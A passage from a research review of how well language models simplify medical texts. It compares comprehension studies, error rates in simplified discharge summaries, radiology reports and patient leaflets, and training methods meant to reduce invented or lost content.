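Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, found that readers understood more after machine-written summaries than after expert-written ones. Their data set, ReLay, covers 50 lay readers who each worked through six Cochrane reviews. For three reviews, participants read the published expert summary. For the other three, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract, then read a new summary that the model wrote using their questions. Three medical annotators had selected the comprehension questions, which asked readers to choose every correct answer.

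Readers averaged 9.83 out of 12 points after the interactive summaries and 9.03 after the expert ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 readers, 27 scored higher with the interactive version, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. They also rated the interactive summaries higher on all nine qualities in the survey. The largest difference was for explaining unfamiliar concepts, where the interactive summaries averaged 4.27 out of 5 and the expert ones 3.82.

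The study can't show how much of this improvement came from the summaries, because readers had also discussed the abstract with the chatbot before answering the questions and probably learned something from that conversation. A fair test of the writing would give people the same summaries without the chat, or let readers of the expert version ask questions too.

The order was also fixed. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so they had practised on three reviews before reaching the interactive ones. Chan and colleagues chose this order because they thought skills learned from the chatbot might improve scores on the expert summaries. They argue against a practice effect because scores did not rise steadily within either half of the study but jumped by 0.70 when the format became interactive. This is reasonable evidence, but three reviews are too few to reveal a gradual trend in 50 people.

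Dropout adds further uncertainty. Of the 83 readers who completed the opening stage, 50 finished the study, and those who stayed may have been more motivated or more comfortable with a chatbot. Each person also saw different reviews in the two halves of the study. The team matched the halves for how familiar the topics were, but not necessarily for how hard the reviews were to understand.

### Why the studies disagree

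GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4, so better writing could explain part of the difference in results. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show how much the models improved.

| Feature | Guo and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
| Readers | 150, each reading one kind of summary | 50, each reading both kinds |
| Conversation before the summary | no | yes |
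| Human summaries | from a range of biomedical journals | from Cochrane |
| Questions | motivation, methods and results | motivation and results |
| Shorter version | human | machine |
| Better understood version | human | machine |

Length may explain these results, regardless of who wrote the text. In both studies, readers understood the shorter version better. The human summaries were the shortest texts in the 2025 study, while in ReLay the interactive summaries averaged 285 words and the expert ones 398. A shorter summary gives readers less to search through and may make the main result easier to find. This explanation is a guess because neither study held length constant, but a future comparison could easily do that.

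Questions about methods may also matter. When Trienes and colleagues recorded missing information, they found that GPT-4 often loses detail about how researchers did a study. A test that includes methods would penalise these losses, but the medical annotators for ReLay deliberately left methods out because lay readers need them less.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether ratings reflect understanding. Guo and colleagues found that people who rated a summary higher tended to answer more questions correctly. The link was strongest for faithfulness, where a rating one standard deviation higher went with a score about five percentage points higher on the questions. In ReLay, ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension (at most 0.08 in either direction).

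These results do not necessarily conflict. The 2025 study found a weak link between ratings and understanding, and ReLay was too small to rule one out. With 50 people, an observed correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true one of about 0.35. Many ReLay readers also gave high ratings and had high scores, which left little variation to compare. Even in the 2025 study, ratings did not identify which group of summaries people understood better. A high rating may be a slight sign that a particular reader has understood a particular summary, but it can't replace a comprehension test for choosing between two ways of writing summaries.

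### Errors in personalised summaries

Chan and colleagues also measured how adapting a summary to its reader affects accuracy. Five models wrote summaries given no information about the reader, a list of facts from the reader's survey answers, or the same facts written as a short first-person life story. GPT-5.2 then checked each claim, comparing restatements of the study with its abstract (faithfulness) and added explanations with five passages retrieved from PubMed. A supported claim earned full credit and a partly supported one earned half.

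| Model | Faithfulness: no profile | Facts | Story | Explanations: no profile | Facts | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 95.2% | 92.3% | 64.2% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 67.1% | 51.5% | 58.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 96.4% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 60.6% | 50.5% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 62.8% | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.9% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 59.6% | 45.6% | 53.4% |

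Personalisation lowered both scores for every model. For GPT-5.2, the shortfall in faithfulness rose from 2.4 points without a profile to 7.7 points with a life story. The explanations lost more, although they are the part of a personalised summary meant to help the reader most. When Chan and colleagues also added examples of what two other, similar readers had wanted, Mistral's faithfulness fell to 57.5%.

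A true explanation earned no credit if the five retrieved passages did not support it, and support for explanations tailored to one person may be harder to find in research papers. The low scores for explanations therefore do not mean that a third or half of them were false. The drop in faithfulness is more convincing because the checker could compare the text with the whole abstract. GPT-5.2 judged its own writing in some of these tests, but it agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 91% of a sample of 77 claims.

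The team also looked for summaries that reinforced biased ideas about protected groups. GPT-5.2 flagged 6.5% of Qwen3's summaries based on a life story, but none of GPT-4o's or its own. This result is much less reliable, since GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 60% of a sample of summaries.

These scores are for summaries written from readers' profiles, while the summaries in the comprehension test drew on readers' questions. Readers rated the interactive summaries higher for faithfulness than the expert ones (4.28 compared with 4.05), but these ratings can't make up for that difference. Like the eight lay readers' ratings of BART's summaries, they show only how faithful the text seemed to people without medical training.

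### Whether readers notice a changed claim

Researchers could test most directly whether lay readers notice changed meaning by altering one detail of a claim, such as its comparator or certainty, in an otherwise accurate summary and asking readers to judge the text with and without the source. None of the three comprehension studies described above did this. Their scores don't show whether a reader who answered wrongly had misunderstood a correct sentence or correctly understood a false one.

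The conversations in ReLay suggest how a misleading statement can affect a reader. Chan and colleagues read the chats of the five people whose scores fell by more than one point in the interactive half. One chat was about a review that found programmes to improve diet and exercise in childcare centres made little or no difference to the children's diet or physical activity. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, which was plausible but not in the abstract, and the reader then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions.

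Another reader asked about two medicines, acetylcysteine and carbocysteine. The chatbot emphasised that they were recommended for children over two, but the comprehension question was about safety concerns in children under two, and the reader chose the older group. A third reader asked only what various scales and types of antidepressant were, and later missed questions about whether the treatments worked and what harm they did.

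These are only a few cases, and some of the drops in score may be due to chance. The five readers had averaged about 11 out of 12 on the expert summaries, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise. But the childcare and medicine examples fit a worrying pattern where the chatbot's text contained nothing obviously false and the reader still came away with the wrong idea.

Readers can also miss a correct warning. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, each with about 200 people, on summaries of popular science papers. The summaries came in three levels of difficulty, with sections that readers could open or ignore. The simplest versions generally worked best for people who knew little about the topic. People who knew more were more likely to skip sections of the simplest versions, and readers skipped the section on the study's limitations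 most often. The papers covered many fields besides medicine, but patients with a long-term illness often know a lot about it and could miss the limitations of a new study in the same way.

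## Tests on discharge summaries, radiology reports and patient leaflets

A plain version of a patient's own record, unlike that of a research abstract, describes the reader, who may act on it the same day. A discharge summary lists which drugs to start and stop, the doses, and when to come back. In a radiology report, the radiologist may list several possible diagnoses without settling on one. A changed word in either document can lead someone to take the wrong tablets or believe they have cancer.

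Patients already struggle to understand the original documents. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of patients who take many medicines misread at least one dosage instruction. Records are harder to rewrite than abstracts because clinicians write them for one another, with local abbreviations and unfinished sentences.

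### Ratings of simplified discharge summaries

Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, had GPT-4o rewrite 20 German discharge summaries of heart patients in two ways. The full-text prompt gave the model the whole summary at once, while the segment-wise prompt gave it the diagnoses, the account of the hospital stay, the medication and the recommendations one at a time in the same chat. Twelve physicians compared the results with the originals, and three of them rated each version, for a total of 60 ratings per method. The table shows how often they agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

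| Statement | Full-text prompt | Segment-wise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The text is correct | 85% | 80% |
| It is complete | 78% | 92% |
| It is harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Patients would understand it | 88% | 97% |
| Median length (originals: 287 words) | 382 words | 866 words |

The segment-wise prompt made the text more complete, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The prompt also tripled the length, and some physicians worried that patients would find the texts too long. Doses were missing only with the full-text prompt.

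The physicians also wrote comments on what could harm a patient.

| Concern | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Wrong or misleading information | 7 |
| Insensitive wording | 7 |
| Wrong drug names or missing doses | 6 |
| Other missing details, such as follow-up | 3 |
| Encouragement to treat oneself | 2 |

One physician objected to a change of tense: "2 vessels WERE blocked, not ARE blocked." A patient who read the simplified version could think that two arteries to the heart still needed treatment. Tense mattered fairly little in most of the research summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee examined, but in a medical history it distinguishes a past illness from a present one. Rust and colleagues suspect that they caused this error by removing dates to protect patients' privacy. A hospital that used complete records might see fewer such errors.

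Simplified text can be insensitive even when it is accurate, and a check of faithfulness would not detect this. GPT-4o described a patent foramen ovale as a small hole in the heart, present since birth. That is what the term means, but a physician pointed out that the description sounds alarming and that the condition is usually harmless.

Rust and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to add lifestyle advice, which was scarce in most of the original summaries. It produced 410 recommendations for the 20 patients. The physicians agreed in 88% of ratings that the advice was harmless, but in only 70% that it suited the individual patient. One physician asked whether the exercise advice was right for someone with Parkinson's disease.

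An earlier American study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (2024), used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 summaries from the hospital group NYU Langone. This lowered the reading level from about 11th grade to sixth or seventh. Two physicians gave the top mark for accuracy in 54% of cases and called the text entirely complete in 56%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI makes physicians’ notes more patient friendly*. The article's conclusion that more than half of the summaries would need no changes doesn't follow, since the accurate summaries and the complete ones may not have been the same. The share that was both could be anywhere from 10% to 54%.

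### Medication changes that disappeared

Discharge instructions tell patients what to do at home. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of an open Mistral model to write these instructions from the rest of the discharge summary. They trained both versions on the same 28,673 real American examples. One version always received a generic 21-word prompt, and the other a detailed 587-word prompt that covered content, tone and safety.

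In one case, the physician had lowered the dose of a blood pressure drug, stopped another, replaced atenolol with metoprolol and prescribed two blood thinners, warfarin and Lovenox. The generic version left out all these changes. The detailed version mentioned metoprolol and the blood thinners but not the instruction to stop atenolol. Alqahtani and colleagues present this output as a success because it captured the "essential substitution". But atenolol and metoprolol both slow the heart, and a patient who still had atenolol at home and wasn't told to stop it might take the two together, with dangerous results.

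In another case, the detailed version told a patient with vertigo that the hospital had started them on Valium, a sedative. Alqahtani and colleagues count this as an invention because the physician's instructions did not mention the drug, but they did not compare the output with the discharge summary the model had received. Doctors sometimes give Valium for vertigo, so the drug may have been in the summary. The generic version contained a much worse error, as it attributed a language disorder and hallucinations to the same patient.

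Two physicians rated the safety of both versions' instructions for 40 patients, without knowing which version had produced them.

| Rating | Generic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 16 |
| Safe after minor changes | 3 | 22 |
| Not safe | 34 | 2 |

The detailed version was clearly safer, but 24 of its 40 texts still needed correction. With only 40 cases, finding two unsafe texts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. Each physician rated a different half of the cases, so nobody can tell whether they applied the same standard.

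It's less clear that the wording of the prompt caused the difference. The generic version put heading symbols in all its outputs, although the physicians' instructions never contained any. A model that had learned from 28,673 examples should have stopped adding them, so its training may have partly failed. The 34 unsafe texts are therefore weak evidence about how a well-functioning model responds to a short prompt.

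### What readers learn from a simplified record

*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of comprehension among patients. GPT-4 translated four discharge summaries into plain language, one each for pneumonia, heart failure, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each of 553 patients at Duke University's hospitals read two originals and two translations, assigned at random. After each one, they answered multiple-choice questions on why the person described had been admitted, what had happened in hospital, which medicines to take afterwards and why a follow-up visit was necessary.

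The average score rose from 1.9 to 3.1 out of 4, and the average reading time fell from 324 seconds to 158. The gain was larger for people who reported little knowledge of health. In a preliminary analysis that adjusted for other measures of health literacy, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than white patients on the originals but only 0.22 points lower on the translations.

A gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and because everyone read both kinds of text, differences between people can't easily explain it. But the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine reports that 1,039 people enrolled and that those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree, so the results may not hold for the patients who struggle most. Kumar and colleagues also tested only four translations, from the prompt that had given the best output, so the study shows how much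 a good translation can help but not how often translations are good. The patients were also reading about someone else.

Holderried and colleagues looked more closely at what readers understood, using 48 standardised patients, people trained to play a patient consistently. Each read a hospital letter and GPT-4's plain version of it, in random order, and answered open questions in their own words with the text still in view. Physicians had listed 24 facts that a patient with each of three chronic conditions should know for their safety.

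| What readers reported | Hospital letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fact reported fully | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Fact reported partly | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Fact not reported | 34.8% | 24.3% |
| Medication facts reported fully | 50.8% | 66.9% |

The plain letters helped most with medication, probably because they explained what each drug was for, whereas the originals only listed the drugs in a table. They helped much less with preventing complications, where a reader has to connect a symptom with an action.

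The table leaves out five of the 72 facts. GPT-4 had omitted them from its letters, so Holderried and colleagues excluded them for both versions. This favours the plain letters, because their readers had no chance to learn those facts. If readers of the hospital letters had reported the five facts as often as the others, counting them would cut GPT-4's lead in fully reported facts from about 7 percentage points to about 4. Holderried and colleagues also analysed all 72 facts and say that the overall pattern did not change, so the benefit appears to be real but smaller than the main figures suggest.

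In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults and 791 medical and nursing students each read one of two letters, depending on whether their age was odd or even. The median comprehension score for the GPT-4 letter was 4 in both groups, compared with 2 among the adults and 3 among the students for the traditional letter. *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* (2025) found that readers understood the rewritten letters better, even though only one readability score had improved significantly.

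These results are more consistent than those for research summaries, where human writers sometimes did better than the model. This is probably because the research summaries were compared with Cochrane's human summaries, which are already in plain language, while the discharge letters were compared with originals written for doctors. Almost any competent plain version of those letters would be easier for a patient to understand.

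Trials with patients' own documents have begun, but they include a human check of the simplified text. The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, describes a German trial that alternately assigned 200 cancer patients to a standard CT report or one simplified by Llama 3.3, which a radiologist had to review. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomised trials in neurosurgery, also with medically checked translations. Such trials can show whether reviewed text helps patients, but not what happens when patients paste a report into a chatbot at home.

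### Radiology reports and lost uncertainty

Radiologists often can't be sure what an image shows, so their reports list possibilities, which early models handled badly. Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, tested the first public version of ChatGPT in December 2022. A radiologist wrote three fictitious reports, and ChatGPT simplified each one 15 times when asked to explain it to a child. Fifteen radiologists each checked one version of every report. They marked incorrect passages in 51% of the 45 versions, listed missing information for 22% and saw potentially harmful conclusions in 36%.

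One of the reports gave glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, as a differential diagnosis (abbreviated "DD"), meaning one of several possible explanations. ChatGPT wrote that the mass "is a type of cancer called a glioblastoma". One radiologist noted that the mass could also be tissue damage from radiation treatment, so the simplified report presented the worst of the possible diagnoses as certain.

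ChatGPT also made findings sound less certain than they were in the original reports. A report on another patient found no evidence of new cancer in the lymph nodes, but the plain version said that "they might have cancer". Other errors were falsely reassuring. One version called a mass of up to 22 millimetres a "small" growth, though it had almost doubled in size, and another said that the brain "does not seem to be damaged".

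These models are very old, and their figures are useful mainly as history. In *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a 2023 review, Xie, Schenck and colleagues report that nearly 30% of radiology summaries from even earlier sequence-to-sequence models contained factual errors. The broadest recent evidence is a 2026 meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues, which covers 38 studies and 12,922 simplified reports. In the 13 studies with usable error counts, a pooled 7.2% of reports contained at least one error (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 10.0%). Two studies counted clinically significant errors, such as a wrong diagnosis, and found them in 0.9% of reports.

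Both figures are less certain than they look. The 13 studies found errors in 353 of 7,774 reports, or 4.5%. The pooled figure of 7.2% is higher because the statistical method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would. Results varied widely between studies, and one study supplied almost half of all the reports in the meta-analysis. The 7.2% and the 0.9% come from different sets of studies, so it would be wrong to conclude that one error in eight is significant. The University of Sheffield's *AI set to make medical scan reports twice as easy to understand* mentions errors in around one per cent of reports, which a reader could easily mistake for the total error rate.

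In a meta-analysis, clinicians rated simplified reports highly for accuracy (4.45 out of 5) and completeness (4.53). They agreed less strongly that the reports were suitable for release to patients (3.93) or had no potential for harm (3.79). GPT-4 scored 4.77 for accuracy and GPT-3.5 scored 4.09, so better models seem to make fewer errors. But the meta-analysis includes few models from after 2024, and none of its studies followed simplified reports in everyday care.

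Alabed and colleagues' meta-analysis doesn't count lost uncertainty separately. Newer models probably still lose it, since Belem and colleagues found that models expressed more certainty when they paraphrased radiology sentences. Lay readers in the meta-analysis rated their own understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for simplified reports and 2.16 for the originals. But patients can't detect lost uncertainty from how clear a report seems, because they could fully understand a sentence that wrongly tells them they have glioblastoma.

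### Leaflets already written for patients

A leaflet carries less immediate risk because it describes a condition in general and is already written for the public. Many leaflets are still too hard to read, and hospitals could use models to simplify them to the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of this use. Only 20 checked whether the content had stayed correct or complete, and their methods varied widely.

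| Method | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Software compares the overall content of two texts | "Near identical" in all four analyses of GPT-4 |
| F1 score | Combines whether statements are correct with whether they are present | 72% to 92% for GPT-4 |
| Expert search for errors | Whether specialists find any factual error | None in eight studies of GPT-4 |
| Expert rating | Accuracy on a five-point scale | 3.55 to 4.1 for GPT-4 |
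| Content retention | Share of outputs that keep at least 75% of the information | 95% for GPT-4, 68% for Gemini |

Krenn and colleagues summarise accuracy as ranging from 48% to 100% and call the lower figures concerning. The 48% comes from a study of only seven radiology leaflets, in which experts' ratings of Gemini's accuracy or suitability ranged from 48% to 71%. The same experts judged at most 14% of its output inaccurate, so a score of 48% did not mean that the other 52% was false. The next lowest result, 52% for GPT-4, came from a study of 77 Spanish leaflets and is more concerning, especially as almost all the other studies used English.

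Researchers gave less attention to completeness than to correctness. In one study, GPT-3.5 kept an average of 80% of the content, and in another, 9% of its outputs stopped before the end. If a leaflet on burns or surgery loses a fifth of its content, the percentage doesn't show whether the missing text was padding or advice on when to call a doctor.

None of the 31 studies asked lay readers whether they understood the text; specialists judged this instead. Across six analyses in four studies, GPT-4 made no factual errors, but the specialists considered its leaflets understandable in only three.

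### Why the error rates cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average all these percentages into one error rate for simplified medical text. But the studies count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rust and colleagues | Ratings | 15% to 20% did not agree that the text was correct |
| *What’s Going On With Me* | Sentences | 3.6% medically incorrect |
| Jeblick and colleagues | Reports | 51% with a passage marked incorrect |
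| Alabed and colleagues | Reports | 7.2% with any error |
| Alqahtani and colleagues | Sets of instructions | 5% or 85% not safe, depending on the prompt |

The second study in the table, *What’s Going On With Me* (2025), is earlier work by Holderried's team on GPT-4's patient letters. Of 860 sentences, 31 were medically incorrect and 207 contained medical information that GPT-4 had added. At an error rate of 3.6% per sentence, a letter of 20 sentences could have up to about a 52% chance of containing at least one error, by the same calculation as for the PLABA scores.

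Counting ratings also doesn't show how many summaries had errors, because several raters may be judging the same fault. For the 20 summaries produced with Rust and colleagues' full-text prompt, raters did not agree that the text was correct in 9 of 60 ratings (15%). Those nine ratings could concern as few as three summaries (15%), if all three raters objected to the same ones, or as many as nine (45%), if each objection concerned a different summary. Some of the nine ratings may also have been neutral.

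The wording of the question matters as much as the unit. In Jeblick and colleagues' study, radiologists agreed in at least 75% of ratings that the simplified reports were factually correct, but they also highlighted incorrect passages in 51% of the same reports. They evidently considered many reports correct overall despite a wrong phrase.

The tasks also differ between studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (2024) had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits from clinicians' notes, without simplifying the summaries for patients. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained unsupported additions and 47% left out something clinically relevant. A model that condenses a whole visit has more chances to omit a finding than one that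 rewrites a short radiology report, so these figures are weak evidence about simplification.

### Which errors experts judged harmful

The kinds of harm experts describe vary less between studies than the rates do. In both detailed discharge studies, physicians worried about missing or wrong medication information. In radiology, experts worried mostly about errors in the diagnosis, such as a possibility stated as a fact, a growing tumour described as small, or a finding assigned to the wrong place. One report simplified by ChatGPT left it unclear which of two brain lesions was growing, and a radiologist warned that this could give the patient false hope.

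The severity of an error depends on what the patient might do as a result, which an error category doesn't capture. One physician in Rust and colleagues' study considered "a different heartbeat" a superficial rendering of atrial flutter, a rhythm disorder. An omitted instruction to stop a drug can look just as minor on an annotation form, but it can put the patient back in hospital.

Newer models seem to do better. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (2026) reports potentially harmful inaccuracies in up to 18% of discharge materials from earlier models and a lower risk with newer ones. These studies did not track whether patients came to harm, so all such figures are predictions by clinicians who read the text. Clinicians may also disagree about what is dangerous. Only one radiologist read each of Jeblick and colleagues'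 simplified reports, and Rust and colleagues did not calculate agreement between their physicians because 20 summaries were too few.

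## Why models change meaning and what reduces it

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models change meaning or introduce errors when they simplify medical text. Models may imitate the habits of human-written references, they may drop precise wording under pressure to write simply, and the source may lack background that lay readers need. Experiments often test these explanations only indirectly. Most remedies reduce some errors but make the text harder to read or introduce other errors.

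### Learning what references usually say

Fine-tuning rewards a model for giving a high probability to each word of the reference. The usual training objective is the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(next word of the reference)

N is the number of words in the reference, and p is the probability the model assigns to each one, given the source and the earlier words in the reference. Training minimizes the loss. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a word with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The formula doesn't measure whether the source supports the word.

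This causes trouble when references often contain a statement that the source lacks. Suppose, as an invented case, that 30% of references say how recent the evidence is, and that nothing in the abstracts shows which ones do. If we treat the statement as a single choice, a model that gives it probability p has this average loss:

average loss = −0.3 × log p − 0.7 × log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the unsupported statement a probability of 30%. A model that gave it a probability of only 1% would have a loss of 1.39. Training therefore teaches the model to write the statement about as often as the references contain it.

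Devaraj and colleagues saw this pattern in 2021 in the BART models they had fine-tuned on 3,568 Cochrane pairs. The most common invention was a statement that the evidence was current to a certain month and year. One output said "The evidence is up-to-date as of February 2016", although the abstract gave no such date. Devaraj and colleagues explain that many Cochrane summaries contain a sentence like this, which the abstracts lack.

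Their preparation of the data probably made the problem worse. They kept only the part of each abstract from the main results onwards, because it matched the plain summaries best. Cochrane abstracts usually give the search date in the earlier section on search methods, so the model was trained to write a date that its input no longer contained. This explanation fits the outputs well, but it is still an inference. A direct test would be to train a second model on references without the search-date sentence and check whether the invented dates disappeared.

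The altered ultrasound sentence, which began "The aim of the review was to find out", may have the same origin, though this is also an inference. Devaraj and colleagues list "What was the aim of this review?" among the headings in Cochrane's plain summaries.

### Training on closely matched pairs

An obvious remedy is to train models on human-written simplifications that stay close to their sources. In *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation*, Chang, Huang and Chen (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on the PLABA collection, where people had rewritten abstracts sentence by sentence. They measured consistency with SummaC and AlignScore, two programs that estimate how well a source supports a text. The table shows four of the models before and after fine-tuning.

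| Model | SummaC | AlignScore | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5 → 70.9 | 73.6 → 88.8 | 11.2 → 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.2 → 61.1 | 73.5 → 81.6 | 10.3 → 12.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.4 → 68.7 | 71.3 → 86.2 | 8.9 → 13.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 44.5 → 56.4 | 81.1 → 75.0 | 8.9 → 12.2 |

SummaC scores rose for all ten models and AlignScore for nine, but every model's text became harder to read, by 1.5 to 4.5 school grades. Chang and colleagues believe that the models had adopted the style of expert writers. Another possible explanation is that the models had learned to change less of the original, since copied text is easily supported by the source and just as hard to read. Adding five similar examples to the prompt had a comparable effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose SummaC score rose from 50 to 60 while the grade level of its text rose from 9.4 to 12.0.

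The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Consistency improved by these scores, but the study can't show how much of the gain came from better references and how much from copying.

### Penalising technical words

BART models fine-tuned on Cochrane text kept much of the technical wording, so Devaraj and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. The method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of chosen words:

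total loss = likelihood loss + α × penalty

penalty = −Σ weight × log(1 − p(technical word))

The penalty is small when the model gives a technical word a low probability and grows steeply as that probability approaches 1. It applies only where the technical word is the model's most probable word. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

Devaraj and colleagues used a word-frequency classifier, rather than a hand-picked list, to decide which technical words to penalise. They penalised the words it had linked to abstracts, especially parts of statistics such as "0", "%", "CI" and "95". By the paper's weighting formula, the penalty for "0" is about seven times the penalty for "bias".

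To copy "95% CI 2.71 to 9.69", a model has to write several penalised symbols, so it learns to leave such details out. This changes the length of the text and how much of it is taken directly from the abstract.

| Text | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Average length in tokens | Four-word sequences also in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 13.1 | 255 | 14% |
| BART without the penalty | 13.4 | 228 | 79% |
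| BART with the penalty | 12.0 | 164 | 49% |

The penalty discourages the model from mentioning confidence intervals but doesn't reward the everyday words for uncertainty that Cochrane's writers use instead. Penalising the word "bias" could even make the model drop a warning that the trials were unreliable. This is only a suspicion, because Devaraj and colleagues did not measure changes in certainty.

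The researchers read the outputs for 40 randomly chosen abstracts. Higher values of α gave shorter and more readable summaries that left out more information. Raising α also made the model more likely to invent content, misspell words and repeat itself, and values of 1,000 or more badly damaged coherence. The misspellings mostly affected the names of drugs and diseases. One output misspelled necrotising enterocolitis, the serious bowel disease from the review of milk feeds, as "necrotise enterulitis".

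This is fairly direct evidence that pressure to simplify can cause errors, because the model and data stayed the same while the pressure increased. The evidence is imprecise, though, since the paper reports no error counts and the researchers judged their own system.

### Rewarding readability and consistency together

Flores, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Text Simplification*, trained BART with two penalties to try to simplify text without inventing details. The readability penalty grows with the Flesch-Kincaid grade of the word the model is about to write. The consistency penalty applies to names, dates and similar details that appear in neither the source nor the reference.

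They also changed how the trained model chooses its words. In beam search, a model extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. Flores and colleagues re-ranked the candidates every few steps with this score:

score = (2 × R × B ÷ (R + B))²

R measures readability and rises from 0 at a reading grade level of 20 to 1 at grade 4. B is based on BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. B rises from 0 at a BERTScore of 0.60 to 1 at 1.00. A candidate at grade 8 with a BERTScore of 0.90 scores 0.56. A simpler candidate at grade 4 with a BERTScore of 0.80 scores 0.44, so it ranks lower. Any candidate that names something absent from the source scores zero.

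A GPT model then checked 50 Cochrane summaries from each system for factual inconsistencies.

| System | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Summaries with an inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 12.2 | 10 of 50 |
| Devaraj and colleagues' penalty | 11.0 | 15 of 50 |
| Consistency penalty only | 11.9 | 16 of 50 |
| Readability penalty only | 8.7 | 41 of 50 |
| Both penalties | 8.0 | 27 of 50 |
| Re-ranking only | 8.6 | 20 of 50 |
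| Both penalties and re-ranking | 7.5 | 38 of 50 |

Adding the consistency penalty to the readability penalty cut the number of inconsistent summaries from 41 to 27, but the most readable system still had almost four times as many as ordinary BART. The paper's introduction describes factual consistency as similar to that of earlier systems, but this is true only of BERTScore, which was 0.871 for BART and 0.866 for the most readable system.

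Flores and colleagues consider the GPT judge too strict. As an example of a minor difference, they cite a summary that uses "self-treatments" for what the source calls "self concocted" herbal prescriptions. This difference may not be minor, because a reader would think that patients had treated themselves, while the source seems to mean remedies that someone had mixed specially.

The design of the consistency penalty helps explain why errors remained. A summary that drops "may" or leaves out the comparison group adds no new name or date, so it isn't penalised. The penalty also doesn't apply to details that appear in the reference, even if they are missing from the source. It can therefore discourage wrong guesses at the date of the evidence, but it doesn't train the model to stop guessing.

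Simpler words did not guarantee that people found the text easier. In a comparison of 30 examples, human evaluators judged the system with both penalties more readable than BART 43% of the time, and judged GPT-4 more readable than BART 93% of the time. Yet GPT-4's text had a higher average reading grade than the system's, at 10.0 compared with 8.0. The evaluators' agreement was close to chance, but a gap this wide suggests that GPT-4 made the text easier in a way the grade formula does not measure. Flores and colleagues think that leaving out minor details helped.

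The trade-off was much weaker for radiology reports, where many sentences were already short. With both penalties, 19 of 50 outputs were inconsistent, the same number as with BART. But the grade fell only from 3.3 to 3.0, and a method that changes little has few chances to introduce errors.

### Background from outside the source

Specialists don't define terms that their colleagues know, so a model that explains a term must usually get the definition from outside the text it is simplifying. It can rely on what it learned in training, which may be wrong, or it can use a reference text that software looks up and adds to its input, a method called retrieval.

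Rosati (2023), in *Background Knowledge Grounding for Readable, Relevant, and Factual Biomedical Lay Summaries*, gives an example from a paper on messenger RNA. The abstract describes how cells process the ends of these molecules. The human-written lay summary first explains that messenger RNA carries the instructions for making proteins, a fact the abstract doesn't mention.

Rosati tested retrieval on research articles from the journals *eLife* and *PLOS*. For each sentence near the start of an article, software searched Wikipedia, Simple English Wikipedia and a collection of scientific abstracts for the best-matching passage. It also looked up definitions in UMLS, a large database of medical terms. A second program ranked the results, and the best ones went into the model's input after the article.

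For a model fine-tuned with all four sources, the average grade level fell only from 15.5 to 15.4, and neither factuality score improved. Giving the model more of the article lowered the grade level to 15.3. So the retrieved passages were no more useful than extra text from the article.

Retrieval affected GPT-3.5 more, which had no special training for the task. Adding definitions from UMLS or passages from Simple English Wikipedia lowered the reading grade level of its output from about 14.2 to 13.4, but its factuality scores were best without retrieved text. Flores and colleagues also tried adding outside knowledge to their training data and found no benefit.

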